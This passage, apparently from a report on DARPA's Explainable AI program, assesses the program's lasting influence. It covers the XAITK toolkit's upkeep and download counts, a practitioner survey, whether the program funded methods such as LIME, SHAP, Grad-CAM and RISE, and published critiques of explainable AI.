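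The best available approach is to base the test on the decision the person will have to make. If an operator must choose missions for an autonomous vehicle, researchers could show the operator new missions, including some unlike any the vehicle has flown, and ask which ones it will fail and why. They could then run all the missions in a simulator and count how often the operator was right.

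## The software left behind and the methods people use

XAITK, the toolkit that DARPA had promised to deliver at the end of the program, included the psychology team's checklist for explanations and Charles River's software for explaining StarCraft agents. DARPA hoped others would refine the toolkit and bring it into defense or commercial use. Critics later said the program produced little of lasting use, and testing that claim requires some agreement on what counts as use.

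Other researchers may cite a method, developers may install it, an organization may use it regularly, or later researchers may build on its central idea. Citations are easy to count but are the least informative, because many papers cite a method only to list it or to beat it in a comparison. An installation shows that a person or an automatic process downloaded the software. Regular use is closest to what DARPA wanted, but companies and armed forces seldom publish it. Influence can outlast the software, but showing it requires evidence that later researchers drew on the earlier work and didn't just ask a similar question.

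### The toolkit and its upkeep

XAITK combines a searchable repository with a common software framework. The repository holds the teams' code, data and papers, each under the license its contributors chose. Anyone who wants to run the code has to work with it as the team left it. The framework was meant to be easier to build on, because a developer can replace one explanation method with another without rewriting the rest of a program.

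Kitware, a software company that had been a partner in the Berkeley team, led the toolkit's creation, according to Kitware's *Understanding AI with Saliency Maps* (2022). The company has kept developing one part of it, a Python package called xaitk-saliency. The package's documentation, from XAITK, covers saliency maps for image classifiers, object detectors, reinforcement learning agents and software that judges whether two images are alike. *Xaitk-Saliency* (2023), by Hu, Tunison and colleagues, gives examples of using the package to compare object detectors and to examine software that tries to recognize the same person in different photographs. If that software mistakes one person for another, a map might show that it matched their jackets.

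DARPA no longer pays for this work. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* (2024) reports that the toolkit moved to a program of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) that develops software for testing AI systems. In November 2024, Kitware (2024) announced a one-year, $2.2 million contract for a second phase. The money also had to cover another toolkit, which alters images in realistic ways to test whether a model still works.

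By February 2026 the saliency package had reached version 0.14.2, with 21 versions in all, according to *xaitk-saliency*, a page on the software package tracker DepScope. A one-year award from November 2024 would normally have ended by then. The documentation credits a CDAO contract, but that doesn't establish who pays for the work in 2026.

XAITK's *Release Notes* list 19 versions, from 0.2.0 to 0.13.0, without dates. In *v0.13.0*, developers added the package's first numerical measure of a saliency map, reorganized the documentation, updated two tutorials and fixed broken links. These changes are typical of a small, well-maintained project, but they all concern the saliency package. They give no reason to think that anyone still maintains the StarCraft software or the other teams' contributions.

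### Counting users

On GitHub, where developers share code, the saliency package had 85 stars by March 2025, almost four years after its creation. A star is a bookmark that any user can add. RepositoryStats' *XAITK / xaitk-saliency* ranked the project about 324,000th of 584,000 by stars, slightly below the typical project in the index. By then developers had made 561 changes to the code, the last of them two days earlier, but this is better evidence of Kitware's diligence than of demand for the package.

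The table uses DepScope's download counts to compare the program's software with other explanation software, including *shap*, *captum* and *grad-cam*. The counts are from different weeks because DepScope last updated its captum page in March 2025 and its shap and xaitk-saliency pages in early 2026.

| Package | What it provides | Downloads per week |
|---|---|---|
| shap | SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs | 3,339,497 |
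| captum | several methods for models built with PyTorch, a popular AI framework | 108,350 |
| grad-cam | Grad-CAM and related saliency maps | 16,509 |
| xaitk-saliency | the XAITK saliency methods | 377 |

These download figures don't show how many people use the software. PyPI Stats, which publishes such figures, warns that they may include automated builds and copies made by mirror sites. A single project that reinstalled xaitk-saliency for 50 automatic tests a day would produce 350 downloads a week, nearly the package's whole weekly total. The figures can also miss users, since one download inside a secure military network might serve a whole office.

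SHAP also has a much larger potential audience, because it works on spreadsheets of customers or patients as well as on images. The grad-cam package is a fairer comparison, since it also makes saliency maps for image models. People download it about 44 times as often as Kitware's package. Mirrors and automatic tests affect every package's downloads, so they are unlikely to account for a gap of that size.

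A named organization that uses the toolkit in its work would settle the matter. Kitware says that XAITK is an essential component of the CDAO's testing program, but in the same announcement it describes wider adoption across the Department of Defense as something still to be achieved, and it names no unit that uses the toolkit. Kitware also reports an honorable mention in PyTorch's 2021 hackathon, a sign that the judges liked the software.

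The Pentagon's continued funding is still a form of adoption, which most research software never achieves. But the intended users are now engineers, while DARPA's promise was to end users. Kitware wants to combine its two toolkits so that saliency maps help explain why a model fails a robustness test. A tester might blur an aerial photograph until a detector misses a truck, then use a saliency map to check whether the detector had been relying on the truck's shadow. This is a sensible use for an engineer, but the program's own studies had given little reason to provide saliency maps to end users.

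### What practitioners report

Download counts don't show why people choose a method or whether it helps them. In *Position*, a paper for the July 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues asked 43 people about a recent project in which they had explained a model. The main results exclude the nine who had used only models that are readable by design. Of the other 34, 24 worked at universities and six in industry.

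| Kind of explanation | What it shows | Users among the 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | how much each part of the input contributed | 24 (70.6%) |
| Concept-based | which recognizable ideas the model represents | 10 (29.4%) |
| Counterfactual | what change would alter the answer | 9 (26.5%) |
| Written by a language model | reasons in ordinary language | 8 (23.5%) |
| Mechanistic interpretability | the computations inside the model | 4 (11.8%) |
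| Data attribution | which training examples mattered most | 3 (8.8%) |

People could name several kinds, and nine of the 34 had also used a readable model. Feature attribution, which includes saliency maps, was clearly the most common kind, but 34 people is a small sample. Even if it had been random, the true share using feature attribution could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 83%. It wasn't random, and Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer.

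The 24 mentions of feature attribution were spread over 16 techniques, each mentioned at least once, so no technique can have had more than nine. The paper doesn't give the count for each technique, so it can't confirm that SHAP is as dominant as the downloads suggest. It does show that specialists in the field have no standard tool, and eight of the 34 said they hadn't known which method to choose.

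When asked why they chose their method, 18 people (52.9%) said it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 (47.1%) said it was popular, and only ten (29.4%) cited rigorous research and testing. These answers make Kitware's repairs to tutorials and links seem worthwhile. They also mean that a method can spread widely without evidence that it works, and that a well-tested method can fail to spread because its code is hard to install.

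The answers on evaluation are more relevant to DARPA's program, which had put so much effort into user studies. Of the 34, four had run a user study, twelve had used a quantitative measure, and eight had either assumed their explanations were correct or never found out. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, eight years after the program's psychologists published their guide to doing so. Lack of time may be as much of a problem as not knowing how, since a user study takes weeks and a saliency map takes seconds.

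Still, 26 of the 34 said the explanations had helped them significantly or moderately. These ratings have the same weakness as the satisfaction scores in the user studies. They are more credible for debugging, one of the common goals, because an engineer can see whether the repair worked.

### Three methods from outside

LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM are among the best-known methods of feature attribution. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), by Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, introduced LIME 15 months before the XAI teams began their research in May 2017.

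LIME explains one answer at a time. It makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words or hiding patches of a photograph, and records how the model's answer changes. It then fits a small linear model to those results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in the small model are the explanation. They describe the big model only in the neighborhood of this one input. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that it isn't clear how a user should interpret the size of that neighborhood.

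Gunning explained the purpose of the XAI program with the example of a classifier that mistook snow for wolves. The example comes from the LIME paper by Ribeiro and colleagues, who deliberately built in the fault by hand-picking the 20 training photographs. They showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, first without LIME's explanations and then with them.

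| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The study had no comparison group, and some students might have thought of the snow on a second look anyway. But an increase from 12 to 25 is large. In Charles River's final StarCraft study, explanations also helped people find a planted fault that can be described in one sentence.

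In the paper, Ribeiro and colleagues also anticipated the idea that Raytheon BBN's team reached at the end of the program, that users should edit explanations to change a system. They had a text classifier that had learned to rely on irrelevant words. They showed its explanations to people recruited online, with no training in machine learning, and asked which words it should ignore. After three rounds of under four minutes each, the retrained classifiers did much better on new text. Raytheon BBN's users, by contrast, undid most of their own good corrections with bad ones. An irrelevant word is probably easier to recognize than a misleading feature of an aircraft.

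DARPA helped pay for the work on LIME, but through a program other than XAI. LIME's acknowledgments list the Office of Naval Research and a research center that belonged to STARnet, a semiconductor-industry program that DARPA co-sponsored. They don't mention the XAI program.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) followed in October, two months after DARPA's call for proposals and seven months before the teams started work. Its input is the last group of pattern detectors in an image network. Each detector k produces a small grid, Aₖ, showing where in the picture it found its pattern. Grad-CAM measures how strongly the score for the chosen answer would respond to a change in each grid, averages that over the grid to get a weight, αₖ, and adds the grids together:

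map = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + αₙAₙ)

Setting negative values to zero removes regions that support a different answer. Without this step, the method's error in locating objects rose from about 60% to 75%. In one network the grids have only 14 × 14 cells, which is too coarse to pick out a thin object such as a bicycle.

The paper gives a good example of how an engineer can use such a map. The maps showed that a classifier trained on photographs from a search engine to tell doctors from nurses relied on faces and hairstyles, so it had learned a gender stereotype. After the researchers balanced the training photographs, the new classifier relied on white coats and stethoscopes and did well on a balanced test.

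Two of Grad-CAM's inventors, Dhruv Batra and Devi Parikh, went on to work on Raytheon BBN's project. The program may therefore have funded some of their later research, but it can't have funded the invention of Grad-CAM.

SHAP appeared in May 2017, the month the XAI teams began. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) tried to unify several existing methods, including LIME, under one theory. They worked at the University of Washington, which led none of DARPA's teams, and they must have done most of the research before any XAI contract could have paid for it.

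SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. It adds the input's features one at a time, measures how much each one changes the prediction, and averages those changes over every possible order. Suppose a classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.50 with no information about a picture, 0.80 given only the snow, 0.55 given only the muzzle, and 0.94 given both.

| Order | Change due to snow | Change due to muzzle |
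|---|---|---|
| Snow first | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.94 − 0.80 = 0.14 |
| Muzzle first | 0.94 − 0.55 = 0.39 | 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05 |
| Average | 0.345 | 0.095 |

The two averages add up to 0.44, exactly the rise from 0.50 to 0.94. Lundberg and Lee proved that, within a broad class of methods, only one way of assigning the credit always adds up to the total change and has certain other desirable properties. Their proof covers the arithmetic, not whether a person who reads "snow, 0.345" will know when to distrust the classifier.

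### RISE, which the program helped to fund

*RISE* is the clearest case of a well-known method that the program helped fund. The DARPA XAI program partially supported the work, according to the paper's acknowledgments. The paper appeared in June 2018, about a year into the first phase. RISE needs no access to a model's internals, so it works on any image classifier that returns a score.

The software lays a coarse grid of seven by seven cells over a picture and keeps or hides each cell at random, with equal probability. It blurs the edges of the resulting mask, shifts it slightly and gives the masked picture to the classifier. After thousands of masks, it combines them in proportion to the scores:

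map = [f(I₁) × M₁ + … + f(I_N) × M_N] ÷ (N × average mask value)

Mᵢ is a mask, Iᵢ is the picture seen through it, and f(Iᵢ) is the classifier's score for the answer being explained. In effect, each spot gets the average score from the trials in which it was visible. If "wolf" averages 0.7 when a patch of snow is visible and 0.5 when the ears are visible, the snow will be brighter than the ears on the map.

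The researchers tested their maps by deletion and insertion. In the deletion test, software removes spots in batches, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records how fast the classifier's confidence falls. The insertion test starts from a blurred picture and restores the spots in the same order. The results below are for one of the two networks they tried.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
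|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

RISE did best on both, and also with the other network. But it used 8,000 masks per picture here, while LIME used its default of 1,000 samples, so some of the difference may come from extra computing. The researchers acknowledge that RISE is slow and sometimes produces noisy maps.

The tests deliberately involve no people. *RISE* argues that leaving them out is fairer, because people judge a map by where they would look themselves. If a classifier recognizes a car partly by the road beneath it, a faithful map should highlight the road, though many people would mark that as a mistake. The argument is right about faithfulness, but because the tests left people out, the program's most visible contribution to saliency maps came with no evidence on DARPA's second promise, that users would understand the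 systems and know when to trust them.

RISE still appears in the literature. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods for object detectors, gives it its own section and praises its "smooth, noise-free saliency maps", which is more than its inventors claimed. One of the two tutorials in Kitware's package also covers D-RISE, a version for object detectors. The review is better evidence of influence, because we would expect a toolkit that grew out of the program to include the program's methods, but neither shows that anyone uses RISE to make decisions.

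### Network Dissection and the insides of networks

Some program money went to a different kind of question, about what the parts of a network represent. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared the units inside image networks, which are their individual pattern detectors, with a large collection of pictures in which people had labeled objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colors. For each unit, they looked for the label whose regions best matched the places where the unit was active. The usual measure of such a match is

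overlap score = area in both regions ÷ area in either region

Suppose a unit is active over 300 pixels, the label "dog" covers 400, and the two overlap on 200. The score is the 200 shared pixels divided by the 500 they cover together, or 0.4. A high score across many pictures suggests that the unit detects dogs. The researchers also asked whether random mixtures of units would match the labels as well as single units did.

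The first version of Network Dissection came out in April 2017, a month before the XAI program's research began. The program helped fund a longer study that November, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), which found that individual units were significantly easier to interpret than chance would predict. Its acknowledgments also list the National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research, MIT and several companies, without giving their shares. The program therefore helped extend Network Dissection but didn't start it.

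| Method | First appeared | Connection with the XAI program |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | February 2016 | none acknowledged; a different DARPA-sponsored program contributed |
| Grad-CAM | October 2016 | earlier than the program's research; two inventors later joined a team |
| Network Dissection | April 2017 | earlier than the program's research; the program helped fund the longer study |
| SHAP | May 2017 | too early to be a product of the program |
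| RISE | June 2018 | the program paid for part of it |

Research on the internal workings of neural networks has since grown a great deal. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 recent papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 31% were mainly about concept-based explanations and 19% about mechanistic interpretability, with some overlap, compared with 18% for feature attribution. This ranking is nearly the reverse of how widely their 34 respondents had used the methods, so practice may be some years behind research, or the newer methods may not yet be very useful outside research.

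Network Dissection looks like a forerunner of this work because it also tries to attach human concepts to the parts of a network. But the November 2017 acknowledgment connects DARPA's program only with that one study. Crediting the program with a share in the later field would require evidence that later researchers took up the method or its findings, and that they got them from the part DARPA helped to pay for. The original version already contained the complete method, so they could have taken it from there instead.

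## What outsiders concluded

Nearly ten years after DARPA's call for proposals, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that critics increasingly question the program's legacy. The paper has 49 authors, some of them at IBM, Microsoft and Google DeepMind. They argue from published studies and logic, without a new experiment, that researchers should stop trying to earn users' trust by explaining opaque models to them.

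The critics they list call explainable AI "in trouble," a myth or already dead. Most of these verdicts are about the whole field, including thousands of papers by researchers DARPA never funded. The program had twelve teams, a set of promises and an end date, so it may deserve a better or worse verdict than the field. Zachary Lipton, one of the listed critics, can't have had the program in mind, because his essay on the "mythos" of interpretability first appeared in June 2016, two months before DARPA asked for proposals.

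### The case against explaining black boxes

Afroogh and colleagues limit their argument to post hoc explanations of complex models, such as deep networks and large language models. They judge these explanations by the program's goal of appropriate trust.

They describe two paradoxes. The first is that an explanation of a deep network can't be both faithful and understandable. An accurate account of everything the network does would be far too complicated for a user, so any explanation a user can follow has to leave out or distort most of it.

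This is a trade-off, but many useful explanations lie between the extremes. Oregon State's reward bars showed six numbers that the agent added up to choose its attack. The bars were readable and accurate, but they didn't show how the agent had arrived at each number.

The second paradox concerns the practice of explaining a black box, M₁, with a simpler stand-in model, M₂:

1. If M₂ matches M₁ completely, then M₁ is no longer a black box and nobody needs a stand-in.
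2. If M₂ matches M₁ only partly, users need a third model, M₃, to explain how the two are related. If M₃ is complete, it makes M₁ readable, so again nobody needs the stand-in. If M₃ is incomplete, users need an M₄, and so on without end.

Afroogh and colleagues compare this to Russell's paradox, which concerns the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. If that set contains itself, then it doesn't, and vice versa. Their argument has no such contradiction, because either of the two cases could be true.

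In the first case, the Charles River team's toy example, the two-layer rent calculation reduces to one short formula. The formula explains the longer calculation completely and makes it unnecessary. That is a good outcome, rather than a failure, for anyone who wanted to understand the calculation.

In the second case, an engineer can check the stand-in without a third model by running M₁ and M₂ on the same 1,000 inputs and counting how often they agree. A partial explanation may also be enough. LIME's highlights described very little of what the wolf and husky classifier computed, but after seeing them, nearly all the students mentioned the snow. The paradox still leaves a practical worry, which is that even if a stand-in is right 95% of the time, a user can't tell which explanations are wrong.

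Substantial evidence supports that worry. Adebayo and others found that some saliency methods, notably Guided Backpropagation, produced similar maps before and after the researchers replaced a network's learned settings with random ones. Such maps can't show what the network has learned. In another study that Afroogh and colleagues describe, a language model chose the protocol for brain scans, and software highlighted the words it relied on. Removing those words made the model perform much worse, which suggested that it did rely on them. But specialists found that the highlights often missed the clinically decisive terms and emphasized generic ones. Nobody could tell whether the model, the highlights or the removal test was at fault.

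One of their most striking figures comes from a study of 457 clinicians, in which a biased AI with explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations didn't reveal the bias, but the figure alone doesn't show whether they lowered accuracy further, because a biased AI would probably mislead people without explanations too.

Several of the other points they use to question the program come from DARPA's own managers. They cite the managers' retrospective for the claims that explanations can overload people, that different users need different explanations, and that developers have benefited more than end users.

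### Certification instead of explanation

Afroogh and colleagues propose four lines of research to replace explainable AI. In the main one, interactive AI, experts in a subject would work with an AI system, test its outputs and certify it. Ordinary users would rely on the certificate, much as patients safely take acetaminophen although scientists don't fully understand how it works.

The other three are less developed. "AI epistemology" would establish when an AI's output counts as scientific knowledge. Under "user-sensible AI", professionals such as doctors or child development specialists would pass on verified results in a form that suits each group. "Model-centered interpretability" would let developers keep LIME, SHAP and similar tools for debugging, without presenting their output to users as reasons for a decision.

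The comparison with acetaminophen works best when a system will face the same conditions in use as in testing. Charles River's Amidar agent did well in its usual game, but its performance collapsed when the researchers filled in one line segment. DARPA's vehicle operator has to choose missions under conditions the designers may not have planned for. Even with a certificate based on earlier missions, that operator would still be largely unsure which missions to choose.

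Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge that expert review could cause delays, introduce the experts' biases and give powerful groups control over who gets certified. They haven't tested whether users make better decisions with certified systems than with explained ones. Their proposal also has much in common with the program's later work. Raytheon BBN's team, for example, had already concluded that people should interact with a system instead of just reading its explanations.

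### What the critics attribute to DARPA

The link between these problems and the program is weaker than Afroogh and colleagues suggest. They write that the program funded post hoc techniques "like LIME and Grad-CAM", but both methods came out in 2016, before the program's research began. The program therefore can't have paid for inventing them, though it may have supported later work on Grad-CAM.

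They also write that the program made post hoc methods mainstream and models that are readable by design something of an afterthought. The first claim is plausible, since DARPA's name and money drew attention to the subject. But several of the program's teams worked on more readable models, and criticism of post hoc explanation doesn't apply to that work. UT Dallas built probability models for video, and Oregon State changed how its agent calculated rewards so that people could see the parts.

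Outsiders' main evidence that explanations are shallow is a scorecard of 34 systems, which comes from the program's own psychology team. The scorecard's designers used their judgment to put the ability of users and systems to correct each other at the top of the scale, and never tested whether it helped people most. Afroogh and colleagues wrongly present the scorecard as a finding that people understand a system best when they have this ability.

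### How many papers test explanations on people?

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, examined the field on a much larger scale. They work at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and the Pentagon's research and engineering office supported the study, so they are outsiders to the program but not to the Department of Defense. Their method had four steps:

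1. Over three months, they and a librarian developed a search of Scopus, a large database of research. They looked for titles and abstracts with phrases such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning". After excluding reviews and papers not in English, they had 18,254 papers, about a quarter of them preprints.
2. They kept papers whose title or abstract had a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". This left 253.
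3. Three people scored each of these papers. They set aside 16 as off topic, which left 237.
4. A paper passed if it described any experiment in which people tested the proposed method. Of the 237, 128 passed and 109 failed.

Of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, 128 (0.7%) reported testing with people whether a method was explainable. Ashley Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory that her team had expected 30% or 40%. In some of the papers without such a test, researchers claimed that their method was explainable by design and so didn't need one. In others, they compared the method's output with labels that people had written earlier, which doesn't show whether anyone understood the output.

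The second step almost certainly makes the figure too low. The search terms don't include "study", so the filter would drop a paper whose abstract reported "a user study with 200 participants" unless it also contained one of the listed phrases. Suh and colleagues never read the 18,001 papers the filter removed, but they count all of them as papers without human testing.

They cite three earlier reviews of smaller sets of papers. Tim Miller and others reviewed papers from one 2017 workshop, Wells and Bednarz covered reinforcement learning, and Nauta and others covered leading AI conferences.

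| Review | Papers | Tested on people |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and others | 23 | none |
| Wells and Bednarz | 25 | 8 (32%) |
| Nauta and others | 300 | about 1 in 5 |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254, of which they scored 237 | 128 (0.7%) |

If one in five of the 18,254 papers had included a test of whether their explanations worked for people, there would be about 3,650 such papers, more than 28 times as many as Suh and colleagues found. They argue that even if their count were ten times too low, the share would be only 7%, but the review by Nauta and others suggests that the error could be larger. 20% isn't a reliable estimate for the whole field either, because papers at leading conferences may not be typical. Even at 20%, four papers in five would have included no such test.

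Many of the 128 tests were also poor. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many recruited college students instead of the pilots or doctors who would use the system. Some asked people only whether they found a method explainable, and others compared the method with an explanation that contained obvious errors.

DARPA's program did much better than this. It planned user studies from the start, and Turek told the National Academies that 12,700 people had taken part. Using the 0.7% figure against the program would mean blaming it for a fault it had worked to correct.

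The contrast is limited, because the program also paid for papers that would have failed the fourth step. The inventors of RISE deliberately tested their maps without people, and nobody looked at the maps in the Guided Zoom experiments. The complaints about quality also apply to some of the program's user studies. Only 20 people rated their trust in Berkeley's car, and many of the other participants were students or online workers.

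### Further criticisms of the field

Eighteen months into the program, Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people should use readable models from the start when a mistake could do serious harm. The main example is COMPAS, commercial software that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 pieces of information, so if clerks got 1% of the entries wrong, about 73% of the forms would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Rudin compares it with three rules that a computer learned from data. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses, and anyone with more than three. On records from Broward County, Florida, the rules were about as accurate as COMPAS.

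Rudin also criticizes DARPA directly, for a chart in its call for proposals that showed more accurate kinds of model as harder to explain. The chart had no data behind it and no units on its axes, and Rudin calls it an example of "blind belief" in a trade-off. On a project to predict failures in New York's power grid, the choice of algorithm changed accuracy by at most 1%. Being able to read the results helped much more, because the researchers could find and fix mistakes in the data.

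This is a fair objection to a premise that DARPA had assumed without proof, but it is not a judgment of the program's results, most of which didn't exist yet. COMPAS is also a weak test of that premise. Rudin notes that it is opaque because its owner keeps it secret and would be readable if published, so the comparison doesn't show that a few rules can replace a deep network. The power grid and court examples mostly used records with meaningful entries, such as a person's age, while DARPA's users had to deal with video and autonomous vehicles. Rudin thinks readable models are possible for images too, but concedes that interpretability is much harder to define there.

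Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects to software that recommends an answer and then defends it. Many people either ignore the recommendation or accept it without thinking. Miller wants the software to give evidence for and against whatever option the user is considering. In one example, a doctor examines a patch of skin that could be any of seven conditions, and the software narrows them to three. The doctor first considers basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. The software shows that the patch's location, color, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its uneven shape, itchiness and recent change of color count against it. The doctor can then check the evidence for and against melanoma before deciding.

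Some experimental evidence supports this idea. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, found that people made more accurate decisions with evidence for and against each option than with recommendations or with explanations alone. They also relied less on the AI, though they were slightly more likely than people given recommendations to reject help they should have used. Miller expects the approach to take more effort and recommends it for important, infrequent decisions. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, takes up the idea and likewise recommends it for fields such as medicine and law. The approach would be less suitable for DARPA's intelligence analyst, who has many alerts to get through.

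Despite the paper's title, Miller argues that only the recommend-and-defend approach to explainable AI is dead, and only for some situations. Miller describes the replacement as a form of explainable AI too. Afroogh and colleagues cite Miller as considering the field dead, but they also include Miller's method in their own proposal.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that years of research into the insides of AI models have produced exciting findings but none that lasted. They criticize mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to trace a model's behavior to particular neurons and circuits, and never mention DARPA. They write that pictures of what a neuron responds to proved hard to interpret, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear role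 until researchers tried a different set of sentences. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a large model that handled one task, but those parts did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders, which try to break a model's activity down into a small number of simpler features, did worse than a basic method at detecting harmful requests.

Saliency maps were the only item on their list that was central to DARPA's program. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite the finding that maps barely changed when researchers randomized parts of a network, but Afroogh and colleagues attribute that result to certain methods, particularly Guided Backpropagation. It doesn't necessarily apply to RISE, which builds its maps from the scores a classifier gives to partly hidden pictures. Randomizing the classifier would normally change those scores, and therefore the map.

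Hendrycks and Hiscott also favor an alternative, representation engineering, which studies patterns across many neurons and which Hendrycks helped develop. A defense of the field, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, accepts that people may reasonably criticize particular techniques, but mainly counters that major improvements in AI have come from studying how networks learn and behave. That is a good reason to keep studying networks, but it doesn't show that explanations help end users.

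### No official verdict

Even critics who name the program tend to judge the whole field. In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman mentions DARPA's work and then concludes that the field has "generally struggled" to make AI understandable, trustworthy and controllable in practice. Newman relies partly on a 2020 study based on interviews with about 30 people at 20 organizations. Most of these organizations used explanations internally to help engineers check their models. Twenty design practitioners at IBM said in another 2020 study that the available techniques mostly fell short of what users expected. Neither study evaluated DARPA's systems.

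*Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* (Brand and Nannini, 2023) similarly describes the real-world effectiveness and adoption of these techniques as questionable. It too is about the field as a whole.

No official or independent evaluation of the whole program is easy to find. The entry from DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, dates from May 2022, after the research had ended, but it still describes what XAI "aims to create" and gives no results. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a survey of research on how people and AI work together, has a chapter on transparency and explainability but does not audit the program. The closest thing to an official evaluation is the 2019 report on the first phase, which the program's own evaluator helped write.

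An internal review may exist, but without a public one, outsiders can't learn how many user studies the teams left unpublished, or whether those studies had worse results than the published ones.

### Did the program's knowledge spread?

Defenders of the program can reply that its main product was knowledge about users and about how to test explanations, so it matters little that few people download its software. Turek's briefing, which presents lessons from user studies, and the psychology team's guide to measurement both support this view. But this knowledge will have a lasting effect only if later researchers use it.

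The program influenced Miller, one of the field's best-known critics. He bases the new approach on a theory of how experts make decisions by Gary Klein and others, and also draws on a 2022 paper by Hoffman and others about how people work out why a system did something. Klein and Hoffman were both on the program's psychology team. Miller's evidence that explanations often have little effect on decisions includes 2021 research by Nourani and colleagues, who worked with the UT Dallas team. The program deserves only part of the credit, though, because Klein's theory dates from 2007, a decade before the program's research began.

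The experiments by Shymanski and colleagues and by Baer and colleagues also follow practices that the psychology team recommended, measuring what people could do as well as how they felt. But Shymanski's group wrote its own satisfaction questions, and researchers were already running such tests before the program started, so the experiments don't show that this good practice came from DARPA.

Ordinary practitioners show less sign of change. In the 2026 survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, few respondents had run a user study, and many didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. Newman's article for Brookings listed better measures among the field's remaining needs, although the psychology team had published a set in 2018.

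Suh and colleagues combine a decade of papers without giving results by year, so their figures can't show whether practice has improved since the program ended. The figures do give a reason to be wary of treating citations as adoption. In 2017, Miller and others complained that researchers weren't testing explanations on people. Only 11 of the 253 papers cited that complaint, and six of those 11 (55%) included a test of their own, almost the same share as among all the on-topic papers (54%).

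The study by Suh and colleagues is itself discouraging for the program's defenders. It is about testing explanations on people, and the Department of Defense paid for it. The researchers scored the papers using a criterion from the 2017 complaint by Miller and others, and their 26 references include nothing by the program's managers or its psychology team.
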